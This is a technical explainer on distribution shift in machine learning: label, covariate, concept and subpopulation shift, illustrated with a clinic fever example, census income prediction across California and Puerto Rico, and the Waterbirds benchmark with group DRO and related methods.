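In covariate shift, v is constant, and in label shift, u is constant. Tasche's 2026 paper, which builds on work by Dong and colleagues, shows that any shift of this form amounts to a label shift followed by a covariate shift. For example, an outbreak may raise the prevalence to 20%, which raises the fever share to 34%. A nurse's screening may then raise the fever share to 41%, and 23.5% of the patients who still come are ill.

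With a yes-or-no input and two classes, the family has a simple description. Multiplying the rows and columns of the clinic's table by constants changes everything except its odds ratio, (90 × 720)/(180 × 10) = 36. Every table with an odds ratio of 36 and a fever share of 41% is therefore a candidate:

| Prevalence | P(ill given fever) | P(ill given no fever) | P(fever given ill) | P(fever given well) |
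|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.12 | 0.004 | 0.96 | 0.38 |
| 14.5% (covariate shift) | 0.33 | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| 30% (label shift) | 0.66 | 0.051 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.91 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.08 |

There is one such table for every prevalence between 0% and 100%. Tasche proved in 2022 that this holds for any two-class problem, however rich the inputs, as long as no input determines the label with certainty. The assumption therefore limits the shape of the shift but does not narrow the range of possible prevalences. Tasche also reports that the estimation method of He and colleagues tended to return plain covariate shift, and that they had to divide the inputs into cells to prevent this but did not explain why.

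The answer is unique again if the covariate part of the shift must leave the class frequencies unchanged. The estimates then come from the same expectation-maximization procedure as under label shift, and the result for the clinic is again 30%. Even with this constraint, the answer may not be unique when the label is a number. In an example in Tasche's 2026 paper, the input has two values, and the share of one rises from about 16% to 40%. He ran the procedure from three different starting distributions. All three runs reproduced the 40% almost exactly but ended with visibly different label distributions.

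Generalized label shift is another approach, which starts from methods that map the inputs to features with the same distribution in source and target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives a small example in which such a method reaches the best possible value of its training objective but has arbitrarily bad target error. Label shift alone can cause errors, because a classifier that uses identically distributed features labels the same share s of patients as ill in source and target. If 10% are ill in the source and 30% in the target, its error rates are at least |s − 0.10| and |s − 0.30|, which add up to at least 0.20.

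Tachet des Combes and colleagues therefore proposed matching the features within each class. This assumes generalized label shift, meaning that label shift holds for some function of the inputs, though not necessarily for the inputs themselves. For example, a clinic that switches to paper forms with a new layout could still rely on the temperatures written on them. If the chosen features predict the label as well as the full input does in both source and target, generalized label shift is a case of factorizable joint shift. Tasche concludes that one might then skip the search for features and run expectation-maximization directly.

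The unlabelled data still do not show which features are stable. Suppose the clinic finds fever in 41% of patients and cough in 51%, and cough used to occur in 60% of the ill and 50% of the well. The fever rate then implies a prevalence of 30%, and the cough rate implies 10%. With large samples, the clinic can conclude that at least one of the two symptoms has changed its relation to the disease, but not which.

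Sparse joint shift, proposed by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, is more useful for estimation. It assumes label shift within each stratum, such as an age group, and lets both the sizes of the strata and the prevalence within each change. The clinic would solve its fever equation separately for children and adults and add up the results. Tasche finds that the answer is usually unique if the classifier is reasonably accurate within the strata. He also suggests checking for ordinary label shift by comparing the stratified and unstratified estimates, which should agree if it holds. Someone still has to choose the strata, and he considers finding them without theoretical knowledge an open problem.

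### How many diagnoses would settle it

Suppose the clinic knows it faces either pure covariate shift or pure label shift. It diagnoses the next 25 patients with fever and concludes label shift if at least 13 are ill, and covariate shift otherwise. This rule is wrong 4% of the time under covariate shift and 5% of the time under label shift. Since 41% of patients have fever, the clinic has to see about 60 patients to find 25 of them. Diagnosing only 11 patients with fever and going by the majority would have an error risk of about 12%.

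If the clinic assumes only that the shift is factorizable, P(ill|fever) still identifies a single row of the family. Diagnosing 100 patients with fever would then estimate a prevalence near 30% to within about 5 percentage points. With no assumption about the shift, the clinic must also diagnose patients without fever, and 100 diagnoses of patients drawn from everyone who comes give a margin of about 9 points. Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, study how to combine a few target labels with many source labels during training. The best weighting depends on the two sample sizes, the distance between the distributions and the complexity of the set of rules.

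All these figures assume that the clinic chooses at random which patients with fever to test. If doctors order the test mainly for those who look worst, the share of ill patients among the tested will be too high, and a pure covariate shift could be mistaken for an outbreak.

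## Concept shift: predicting income in California and Puerto Rico

Importance weighting requires P(Y|X) to be the same in source and target, and correcting class frequencies requires the same of P(X|Y). Under concept shift, both change. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies such a case using records from the American Community Survey, a yearly census survey. The task is to predict whether a working person earns more than $50,000 a year from nine features, including age, sex, education, occupation and weekly hours.

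An XGBoost model trained on 20,000 Californians had an accuracy of about 81% in California and 10.3 percentage points lower in Puerto Rico. XGBoost adds up many small decision trees and does well on tabular data. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) gives a method for comparing two populations on the kinds of people found in both. That method attributes 89% of the drop in accuracy to a change in P(Y|X) and the rest to a change in P(X).

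The loss of 10.3 points understates how badly the model does in Puerto Rico. In the census samples, 41% of Californians earn more than $50,000, but only 11% of Puerto Ricans do. A rule that predicts "below" for everyone would therefore be right about 89% of the people in Puerto Rico. The California model is right about 71%, so it makes roughly 2.7 times as many errors as that rule.

Part of the change may be label shift, since the 89% covers changes in P(Y|X) from any cause. Given how common high incomes are in the two places, the label shift formula divides everyone's odds of a high income by about 6, so a profile with a 71% chance in California would have a 29% chance in Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues do not separate this effect from concept shift in the narrower sense.

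### A variable that nobody recorded

They suspect that the usual cause of a change in P(Y|X) is a missing variable. Take a group of people who all have the same recorded profile but work in two sectors, and suppose the records don't show who works where. In the first sector 80% of them earn more than $50,000, in the second 30%. In the source, half of them work in the first sector, so

P(above|profile) = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.55,

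and the best guess is "above". In the target only 20% work in the first sector, so the probability is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40, and the best guess is "below". Pay within each sector is the same as before. The best guess flips as soon as the first sector's share drops under 40%.

| Rule for this profile | Error in the source | Error in the target |
|---|---|---|
| Always "above" | 45% | 60% |
| Always "below" | 55% | 40% |
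| "Above" in the first sector, "below" in the second | 25% | 28% |

If the records included the sector, the same event would be a covariate shift, and the old rule would still be the best one. The change at the ageing clinic was also a covariate shift once the records included age.

A missing variable causes concept shift only if it affects the label among people with the same recorded features and its distribution among those people differs between source and target. Recording the variable removes the shift completely only if nothing else changed. For example, if each sector also paid less in the target, P(Y|X) would still differ after sector was added to X.

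### How common concept shift is in tables

Liu and colleagues built a collection of shifts called WhyShift from five datasets. Three come from the census survey: income, whether a young adult still lives at last year's address, and whether a person with a low income has public health insurance. The other two concern taxi rides (does the ride take more than 30 minutes?) and road accidents (does the accident cause a long delay?). They trained 22 methods, with 200 configurations each, and picked seven shifts to show in detail:

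| Task | Source and target | Loss of accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y given X) | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Address | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi | New York City, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Insurance | New York in 2010, New York in 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
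| Income | Mostly younger, mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Changes in X dominate in the last two rows. The researchers constructed the last shift by drawing 80% of the source from younger people and 20% from older ones, and reversing the proportions in the target. Age is part of X, so P(Y|X) stayed the same by design.

R² measures how well a straight line predicts a model's target accuracy from its source accuracy. When it is high, the model that does best on the source is a good choice for the target. R² is highest in the two shifts dominated by X, but among the other five it doesn't vary regularly with X's share. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) reports a strong linear trend for tables, so a weak trend is not a general property of tabular data.

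For the wider set of pairs, Liu and colleagues give three figures for the prevalence of concept shift. Among pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 points:

- 87.2% owe more than half of the loss to P(Y|X).
- 70.2% owe more than 60% of it to P(Y|X).
- 80% are "primarily" due to P(Y|X), with no cut-off given.

The main text says that there are 169 such pairs, but an appendix says that 169 is the number of all pairs in the seven settings, whatever the loss. The arithmetic supports the appendix, because no whole number out of 169 comes to 87.2%, while 41 out of 47 does, and 33 out of 47 comes to 70.2%. These two percentages may therefore describe only 47 pairs, though multiples of 47 also fit.

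The 80% figure may come from a larger table, which covers 22 settings and all pairs with a loss of more than 5 points. Its entries add up to 280 of 350 pairs where changes in P(Y|X) account for more than half of the loss. One entry must be a misprint, since it lists 31 pairs for accidents in California, a source with only 13 targets. Changes in X dominate in seven of the 22 settings: three of the four accident settings, both comparisons over time and both constructed age shifts.

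All three figures support the same broad conclusion for these datasets, which cover only the economy and transport. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts*, the November 2024 revision of the study by Liu and colleagues, still finds P(Y|X) shifts most prevalent across 60,000 configurations, and reports that robust methods do no better than ordinary ones. In the original study, tree ensembles such as XGBoost were competitive on the target in six of the seven settings, but they lost as much accuracy between source and target as other methods did. They probably did well on the target because they fitted the source better.

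### Why unlabelled data and a single model fall short

In the two-sector example, each profile is as common as before, so no method can detect the change from unlabelled target records. Temperature readings could not show that the definition of the disease had widened for the same reason. A correction for label shift would leave the predictions as they were because the inputs have not changed.

Even with plenty of labels from both places, one model may not fit both, because it gives only one answer per profile. In the example, the best answer is "above" in the source and "below" in the target. The errors over the two places add up to 1.05 for "above" and 0.95 for "below". Using a separate rule for each place would reduce the sum to 0.85. In the bound R_Q(f) ≤ R_P(f) + d + λ, λ is the smallest sum that a single rule can reach. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time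 Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, use a version of this bound for training on a mixture of source and target labels. If the target errors have weight α, the terms for d and λ are multiplied by 1 − α. Raising α therefore shrinks both terms, but it increases the sampling noise when there are few target labels.

A model that receives the place as an extra input can give different answers in different places, but it needs labels from both California and Puerto Rico to learn the right ones.

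### Labels from where the relation differs most

Since target labels are expensive, it matters whose labels one collects. Liu and colleagues propose a search for the people for whom P(Y|X) differs most between source and target:

1. Train a classifier to tell source records from target records.
2. Use its probabilities to weight both samples towards people who are common in both places. A source record gets a weight proportional to Q(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)) and a target record a weight proportional to P(x)/(P(x) + Q(x)).
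3. Fit one income model to the weighted source and another to the weighted target.
4. Fit a small decision tree to the gap between the two models' predictions, and read off the branch where the gap is largest.

If a kind of person is four times as common in the source as in the target, each source record of that kind gets a weight of 0.2 and each target record 0.8. That kind of person then has the same total weight in both samples, so the two models differ because of P(Y|X) rather than the mix of people in their training data.

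For California and Puerto Rico, the tree picked out women aged 31 or older with a college education who work 35 to 49 hours a week in fields such as management, business, finance, law and education. The researchers then added 250 labelled Puerto Ricans, chosen either at random or from this group, to the 20,000 Californians. For all five kinds of model, labels from the group raised accuracy more than random ones did. The advantage also appeared with 100, 200 and 300 labels.

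Liu and colleagues call this a heuristic vignette, and it has two weaknesses. First, the search fits a model to labelled target data, so the method needs more than the 250 labels, and anyone with enough labels to find the group could also train on them directly. Second, the group is roughly where a pure label shift would produce the largest gap. Dividing the odds by 6 cuts a 71% chance of a high income by 42 points but a 10% chance by only 8, and well-educated full-time workers in business tend to have a middling to high chance in California.

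Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, developed the idea into a statistical test. They first check whether a change in X or in P(Y|X) causes an unacceptable loss in any subgroup, and then whether a change in a few specific variables can explain it. In experiments on real data, the results suggested targeted fixes that reduced the loss.

Target labels also help in choosing among models. When Liu and colleagues used labelled Puerto Rican data to choose each method's configuration, tree ensembles and distributionally robust optimization (which trains for the worst distribution within some distance of the source) both improved substantially. Choosing by worst-group accuracy on Californian data made no significant difference.

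### Adding English

Many of the jobs in the group depend on communication, and most people in Puerto Rico speak Spanish, so the researchers added a census variable for how well each person speaks English. The loss of accuracy between California and Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1, and all 22 methods improved. Namkoong cites this result in the talk *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts* to argue that better data can do more than better algorithms.

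If pure label shift had occurred on all ten variables, the odds would still have fallen by a factor of 6, and including English would not have helped this much. The result is therefore good evidence that a missing variable was involved, but weaker evidence for Liu and colleagues' further suggestion that P(Y|X) is similar in the two places once English is included. The model with English classifies about 80% of Puerto Ricans correctly, while always answering "below" is correct for about 89%. If P(Y|X) were the same, the best rule for California would also be the best rule for Puerto Rico, and it could not do worse than a constant answer. Either other things differ as well, or 20,000 Californians are too few to show how income depends on all ten variables for people like those in Puerto Rico.

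The same variable brought no significant improvement in South Dakota, presumably because too few people there speak English poorly for language to explain the difference from California. Finding a missing variable therefore takes knowledge of the particular target, and a variable that helps with one target may not help with another.

### Letting a language model read the table

Zeng and colleagues tried to supply missing knowledge without adding a column. They turned each census record into sentences of the form "The [feature name] is [value]" and used a language model to convert the text into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. They then trained a small neural network on the embeddings of 20,000 source records. They hoped the language model had learned enough about jobs and places from its training text to make up for some of what the table leaves out. They tested every ordered pair among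 51 places, including the states and Puerto Rico, on the three census tasks, for a total of 7,650 combinations. Most of the loss in performance again came from changes in P(Y|X).

They measured performance by macro F1, an average over the two classes of a score that combines how many members of the class the model finds and how often it is right when it predicts that class. The rule "everyone is below", which has 89% accuracy in Puerto Rico, has a macro F1 of only 0.47. The table shows how often the network on embeddings beat all methods that used the table directly, counting only pairs where the best method led by more than one point:

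| Task | Embeddings | Embeddings, then 32 target labels for further training |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 85% | 86% |
| Address | 78% | 86% |
| Insurance | 45% | 56% |

Embeddings alone did not reliably help. On the insurance task, a neural network did worse with them than with the plain table. Further training on 32 target labels helped most where the concept shift was strong. On the insurance task, it added 1.2 points on average over all 2,550 pairs and 5.4 points over the 500 pairs with the largest change in P(Y|X). Adding a description of the state's economy from Wikipedia helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

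The full procedure needs 64 target labels, 32 for further training and 32 for validation to choose the network's configuration. Even the networks without further training used the 32 validation labels. Zeng and colleagues also chose the validation examples to have equal numbers from each class, and finding 16 people in Puerto Rico who earn more than $50,000 means asking about 150 people. Splitting the 64 labels between validation and further training worked clearly better than using all 64 for validation when predicting address and insurance, but only marginally better when predicting income.

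### Are images and text safer?

Liu and colleagues expect less concept shift in images and text, because the pixels or words usually contain most of the information needed to determine the label. Zeng and colleagues say the same of images. Neither group tested this, since both used only tabular data.

As in the two-sector arithmetic, P(Y|X) always stays between the lowest and highest probabilities among the hidden groups, so it changes little when the groups nearly agree. If 99% of one group of annotators and 97% of another label a photograph "dog", no change in the mix of annotators will bring the probability near one half. If the figures are 80% and 30%, a moderate change is enough to do so. Ordinary object recognition is therefore fairly safe from this kind of concept shift.

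Other labels for images and text are less fully determined by the input. Graders in two clinics may disagree about the same faint spot on a retina. The words of a product review don't determine its star rating, because some reviewers are more generous than others. A change in who writes the reviews is therefore a change in a missing variable. The right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" changes over time. Liu and colleagues make an exception for severe labelling noise, but the star ratings and the answers about the prime minister aren't noisy, because each is correct when someone records it.

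Concept shift isn't always large in tabular data. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest demographic group in five standard tabular benchmarks, such as white men, and tested them on the smallest, such as non-white women. The models made only slightly more errors on the smaller group than the best model for that group, which suggests that P(Y|X) was similar for both groups. How fully the recorded inputs determine the label seems to be a better guide to the risk of concept shift than whether the data are tables, images or text.

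## Subpopulation shift: birds on the wrong background

A clear photograph of a bird leaves little doubt about what kind of bird it is, so concept shift should be a small risk for bird classifiers. They can still fail when the same kinds of photograph turn up in other proportions. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a data set called Waterbirds to study this problem. They cut birds out of one collection of photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and all other species count as landbirds. The backgrounds show either water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest), and the task is to tell the two kinds of bird apart. In the training set, 95% of each kind are on the background that suits them:

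| | Land background | Water background | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 | 3,682 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 | 1,113 |
| All | 3,554 | 1,241 | 4,795 |

A rule that labels every image with a water background "waterbird" and every other image "landbird" is right about 4,555 of these images, or 95%, and wrong about the other 240.

Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network already pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. After 300 epochs it classified every training image correctly. On test images its average accuracy was 97.3%, with the groups weighted by their training shares, but only 60.0% in the worst of the four groups. Since it made no mistakes on that group's training images, it had presumably memorized many of them.

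### The same groups in different shares

In a subpopulation shift, source and target are mixtures of the same groups:

P = Σ α_g P_g and Q = Σ β_g P_g.

Here P_g, the distribution of inputs and labels within group g, stays fixed while the group shares change from α_g to β_g. If the groups are the classes, this is label shift. In Waterbirds, each group is a combination of bird type and background.

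Suppose one group makes up 95% of the source data and another 5%, and a classifier is right about 97% of the first and 60% of the second. Its source accuracy is 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60%, or 95.2%. If the two groups become equally common, its accuracy falls to 78.5%, even though its accuracy on each group is unchanged.

If we know the target shares, we can correct the risk with importance weights, giving each example the weight β_g/α_g of its group. The weight is 0.53 for the common group and 10 for the rare one, so their error rates of 3% and 40% contribute 1.5 and 20 points to the target error of 21.5%. For a target with equal numbers in all four Waterbirds groups, the weights run from 0.34 for landbirds on land to 21 for waterbirds on land, and the 4,795 weighted images carry about as much information as 650 unweighted ones.

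Often nobody knows the target shares. The target risk is then an unknown weighted average of the group risks,

R_Q(f) = Σ β_g R_g(f),

where R_g(f) is the average loss in group g. A weighted average cannot exceed its largest term, and it equals that term when the whole target consists of that group. Therefore

max over all shares β of R_Q(f) = max over g of R_g(f).

In the two-group example, the error is 3% plus 37% times the share of the rare group, so it lies between 3% and 40%. Overall accuracy therefore cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy of 60%, however the shares change, as long as the distribution within each group stays the same.

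### Training for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) uses this worst case as its training objective. It looks for the parameters θ that minimize

max over g of (1/n_g) Σ L(f_θ(x_i), y_i),

where the sum runs over the n_g training examples in group g. Researchers had used the idea before 2019, but mainly for models that cannot fit all their training data. Sagawa and colleagues applied it to large networks and gave an algorithm that keeps a weight q_g for every group, with the weights adding up to 1. Each step works as follows:

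1. Pick a group g at random, draw a training example from it and compute the loss.
2. Multiply q_g by e^(η · loss), where η is a step size, and rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
3. Change θ by a gradient step on this example, with the size of the step multiplied by q_g.

If two groups start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.1 and 1.0, and η is 0.1, the weight of the group with the higher loss rises to 0.71 after ten examples from each. If training then brings its loss below the other group's, its weight falls again. Sagawa and colleagues found that an earlier algorithm, which picked the group with the worst average loss at each step, was unstable in some settings. They prove that for convex losses, the error of their own algorithm shrinks like 1/√T with the number of steps T. Their algorithm takes less than 5% more time than ordinary training.

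The moving weights can reach solutions that fixed weights cannot. Suppose that a training procedure can produce only three models, with these losses in two groups:

| Model | Group 1 | Group 2 | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Model C has the lowest worst-case loss, but no fixed group weights select it. If the groups have weights w and 1 − w, A has a weighted loss of 1 − w and B has w, so at least one of them is always at 0.5 or less, below C's 0.6. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar counterexample for non-convex losses. They also prove that suitable weights always exist when the losses are convex, although finding them is as hard as solving the worst-case problem.

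### Why group DRO needs strong regularization

Like importance weights, group DRO loses its effect in a network that fits every training example, because the loss is then almost zero in every group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting everything, either with an L2 penalty 10,000 times the usual size or by stopping after a single epoch. These are the test accuracies on Waterbirds:

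| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual settings | 97.3% | 60.0% | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Strong L2 penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| One epoch | 93.8% | 6.7% | 93.2% | 86.0% |

Regularization helps group DRO and makes ERM much worse. With the strong penalty, the network can't classify every training image correctly, and under ERM most of the errors fall on the small groups, where they barely affect the average. Worst-group training accuracy was 35.7% with ERM and 97.5% with group DRO.

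Sagawa and colleagues conclude that group DRO does no better than ERM under the usual settings. This matches their results on two other data sets, CelebA (photographs of celebrities sorted by hair colour) and MultiNLI (pairs of sentences that may contradict each other). But on Waterbirds, group DRO was 17 points ahead even without extra regularization.

Small groups also lose more accuracy between training and test. With the strong penalty, the gap was 15.4 points for the smallest group and 1.0 for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues corrected for this by adding C/√n_g to each group's training loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the number of training examples in the group. The best value on Waterbirds was C = 2, which adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Training then concentrates on the small group until its loss is lower than the large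 group's by the difference. This raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

After a wider search over settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 63.7% for ERM, 88.0% for training that sampled all groups equally often, and 91.4% for group DRO. On the sentence pairs, equal sampling did worse than ERM (64.8% against 66.4%), while group DRO reached 77.7%.

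### Throwing data away, or retraining one layer

Two methods that need less computation soon did about as well on Waterbirds. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, cut every group down to the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds this leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images, under 5% of the training set, in which the background no longer predicts the bird. Removing examples, unlike weighting them, can move the boundary a large network learns, so the method doesn't depend on regularization. Averaged over four data sets, balanced subsampling lost 1.5 points of worst-group accuracy when the researchers allowed only weakly regularized models, while group DRO lost 10.3. An epoch took a median of 5 minutes instead of 39.

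The other method retrains only the last layer. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network with ERM on the full training set, then replaced its last layer with one fitted by logistic regression on a held-out set with equal numbers of images from every group.

This works only if the earlier layers have learned to recognize the birds. To check, Kirichenko and colleagues tested ERM networks on birds against a plain grey background. A network trained with the usual 95% of birds on matching backgrounds had a worst-group accuracy of 73.8% on ordinary test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Even a network trained only on birds on matching backgrounds scored 38.4% on the ordinary images and 94% on the grey ones. All these networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped. In other tests,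 small networks without pretraining had to classify a picture and ignore the handwritten digit above it. When the pictures were cars and trucks and the digit matched the label in every training example, the later retraining could not fully recover the information about the vehicle.

Worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds from these three papers are historical figures, because they come from one older type of network:

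| | ERM | Group DRO | Balanced subsampling | Last-layer retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sagawa and colleagues | 63.7% | 91.4% | | |
| Idrissi and colleagues | 85.5% | 87.1% | 89.1% | |
| Kirichenko and colleagues | 74.9% | | | 92.9% |

The most variable column is ERM. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 combinations of settings for each method and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images. The lead of group DRO over ERM was 28 points in 2019 and less than 2 points in their comparison. (Anyone who looks up the group sizes in the papers by Idrissi and by Kirichenko will find the two kinds of bird swapped, which makes landbirds on water the rarest group. The description by Sagawa and colleagues implies the sizes in the table at the start of this section.)

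Last-layer retraining also benefits from extra training data. In the Waterbirds validation set, half of each kind of bird appears on each background, so its 1,199 images probably include around 140 waterbirds on land, more than twice as many as the training set. Kirichenko and colleagues trained the last layer on the validation images, while the other methods used them only to choose settings. Kirichenko and colleagues argue, reasonably, that anyone who has group-labelled data should train on it.

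Neither low-compute method is best on every dataset. On the sentence pairs, balanced subsampling had a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for group DRO. Idrissi and colleagues suspect that the misleading clue in the sentence pairs, words like "never" in the second sentence, occurs in too few examples to justify discarding most of the data.

Recent work builds on group DRO. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, apply it to TabPFN, a pretrained network that predicts the labels of new table rows by comparing them with labelled ones. In a simulation with four groups, two of which made up 90% of the training data, TabPFN's accuracy was about 66% averaged over groups and about 31% in the worst group. Kim and colleagues then trained only 8,320 of its parameters, or 0.016%, with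 the group DRO objective. As in last-layer retraining, they left the learned representation alone and changed how the network uses it. For a typical row from a rare group, the share of attention going to labelled rows of the same group rose from 0.23 to 0.56. They report large gains in worst-group accuracy on five real tables as well.

### Four types of subpopulation shift

Waterbirds combines several problems that can also occur separately. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, split the input into core features, which determine the label, and attributes, such as the background, which don't. Bayes' rule then gives

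P(y|x) = [P(core|y)/P(core)] · [P(a|y, core)/P(a|core)] · P(y),

where a stands for the attributes. They assume that the factor for the core features is the same in source and target, so a shift has to come through the attributes or through the class frequencies P(y). For a bird too blurred to recognize, a water background multiplies the odds of a waterbird by 0.95/0.05, or 19, in the Waterbirds training data. In a target with half of each kind on each background, it should leave the odds unchanged.

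This gives four basic types. The last two columns of the table show how much balanced training changed worst-group accuracy relative to ERM, apparently in percentage points. Yang and colleagues balanced either the training of the last layer or that of the layers below it, which produce the representation:

| Type | In bird photographs | Balanced last layer | Balanced representation |
|---|---|---|---|
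| Spurious correlation | Waterbirds are mostly on water, landbirds mostly on land | +8.1 | −0.3 |
| Attribute imbalance | Few birds of either kind are on water | 0.0 | +1.1 |
| Class imbalance | Few of the birds are waterbirds | +11.9 | −0.2 |
| Attribute generalization | The target has birds on snow, the source has none | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models to test 20 methods on 12 data sets of photographs, text, chest X-rays and clinical notes. They sorted the data sets by dominant type of subpopulation shift, although most contain several types. In their hardest setting, with no group labels for training or validation, the methods consistently beat ERM under spurious correlation and class imbalance, improved on it only slightly under attribute imbalance, and did worse than ERM under attribute generalization.

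The average gains over ERM were modest. Mean worst-group accuracy across the 12 data sets was 59.9% for ERM, 64.5% for group DRO and 66.2% for last-layer retraining. Four of the 16 alternatives in the main results did worse than ERM. Larger and more varied pretraining data also consistently raised worst-group accuracy.

These results limit the claim that ERM already learns good enough features. Rebalancing the last layer helps when the network has learned the right features but combines them badly, as in Waterbirds. It doesn't help when the training data has too few examples of an attribute, or none. Even the gain from a balanced representation under attribute imbalance, which Yang and colleagues call notable, is only 1.1. Under attribute generalization, subpopulation shift becomes domain shift, where researchers look for features whose relation to the label is the same in every domain.

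### Choosing a model without group labels

Group labels matter more for model selection than for training. Idrissi and colleagues used group-labelled validation data to choose the settings for every method they compared. When they chose by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

Yang and colleagues found that worst-class accuracy is a better substitute and needs only ordinary labels. On six data sets, they compared several criteria for when to stop training against an ideal choice that uses the test groups. Relative to that choice, stopping at the highest worst-class accuracy lowered worst-group accuracy by 1.8 points on average, and stopping at the highest overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0. Overall accuracy can be high even when a model does poorly on a rare class, but worst-class accuracy will then be low.

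However, worst-class accuracy can't reveal every weak group. Suppose a network recognizes 99% of waterbirds on water and 60% of those on land. In a validation set with the same proportions as the training set, its accuracy on waterbirds is 97%, which hides the weak group. In the balanced validation set of Waterbirds, it is 79.5%. The criterion did worst on the celebrity photographs, where it lost 5.0 points. The small group there, blond men, makes up only about 6% of the blond people, so accuracy on blond people depends little on how well the network does on the men.

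Improving worst-group accuracy can also lower precision, the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the precision of the class where it is lowest. Suppose a classifier recognizes 90% of waterbirds and 98% of landbirds, in the Waterbirds proportions. About 93% of its "waterbird" answers are right. If we shift its threshold so that it recognizes 95% of waterbirds and 93% of landbirds, the lower of the two accuracies rises from 90% to 93%, but only 80% of its "waterbird" answers are right. In medical diagnosis, a similar change would mean many more false alarms.

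### What group labels identify

The worst group is undefined until someone specifies the groups. If we know only that a classifier is right 95.2% of the time and that a group makes up 5% of the data, the classifier's accuracy on that group could be anything from 4% to 100%. We need group labels to measure it.

The group labels don't have to be perfect. Sagawa and colleagues repeated the hair-colour experiment without giving the algorithm labels for who was male. They instead used whether a person wore lipstick, along with four irrelevant traits such as glasses, which produced 64 groups. Worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the algorithm had the right groups and 37.8% for ERM.

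Several methods guess the groups. Just Train Twice trains a network briefly, then trains a second network on data that repeat the first one's mistakes many times, on the assumption that these are mostly examples without the misleading clue. On Waterbirds, Idrissi and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 85.6% for this method and 85.5% for well-tuned ERM. Kim and colleagues instead cluster the examples of each class by the pretrained network's internal representation and treat the clusters as groups.

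Guessing cannot help if a group is absent from training. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training set that contains only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. If the task were to name the background instead of the bird, the images and the labels 0 and 1 would be exactly the same, but the background would be the right clue and the bird the misleading one. No algorithm can determine from these data alone which task is intended. In the real Waterbirds set, the 240 exceptions rule out the background as the answer. Without such exceptions, the information has to come from elsewhere. Liu and colleagues take it from the word "bird", using a pretrained model that links text to images to find the part of each photograph that the word describes.

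With group labels in the target, one can also estimate the new shares without any new class labels. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (Cheng, Maity and colleagues, 2025) assumes that label shift holds within each group, as in the sparse joint shift of Chen, Zaharia and Zou. Here the groups are the two backgrounds, so the assumption is that waterbirds on land look the same in source and target, however many there are. The clinic's fever equation then applies to each background separately, with a bird classifier's predictions in place of fever.

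Cheng and colleagues prove that the shift is identifiable if the ratio of target to source probability has an exponential form, no input determines the label with certainty, and the rest of the input is informative about the label within enough groups. With two backgrounds, the last condition means that the bird must be informative on both. The estimate can still be poor, because even with held-out images, the classifier's accuracy on waterbirds on land would be measured on only 56 examples. An accuracy of 90% would then have a standard error of about 4 percentage points.

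### When the groups change inside

All these guarantees assume that each P_g stays fixed. If the 56 waterbirds on land in a training set were mostly ducks and those in the target were mostly gulls, the classifier's accuracy in that group might fall from 60% to 40%. Its accuracy in the target could then be lower than 60%. With equal shares in the two-group example, the average would be 68.5% instead of 78.5%.

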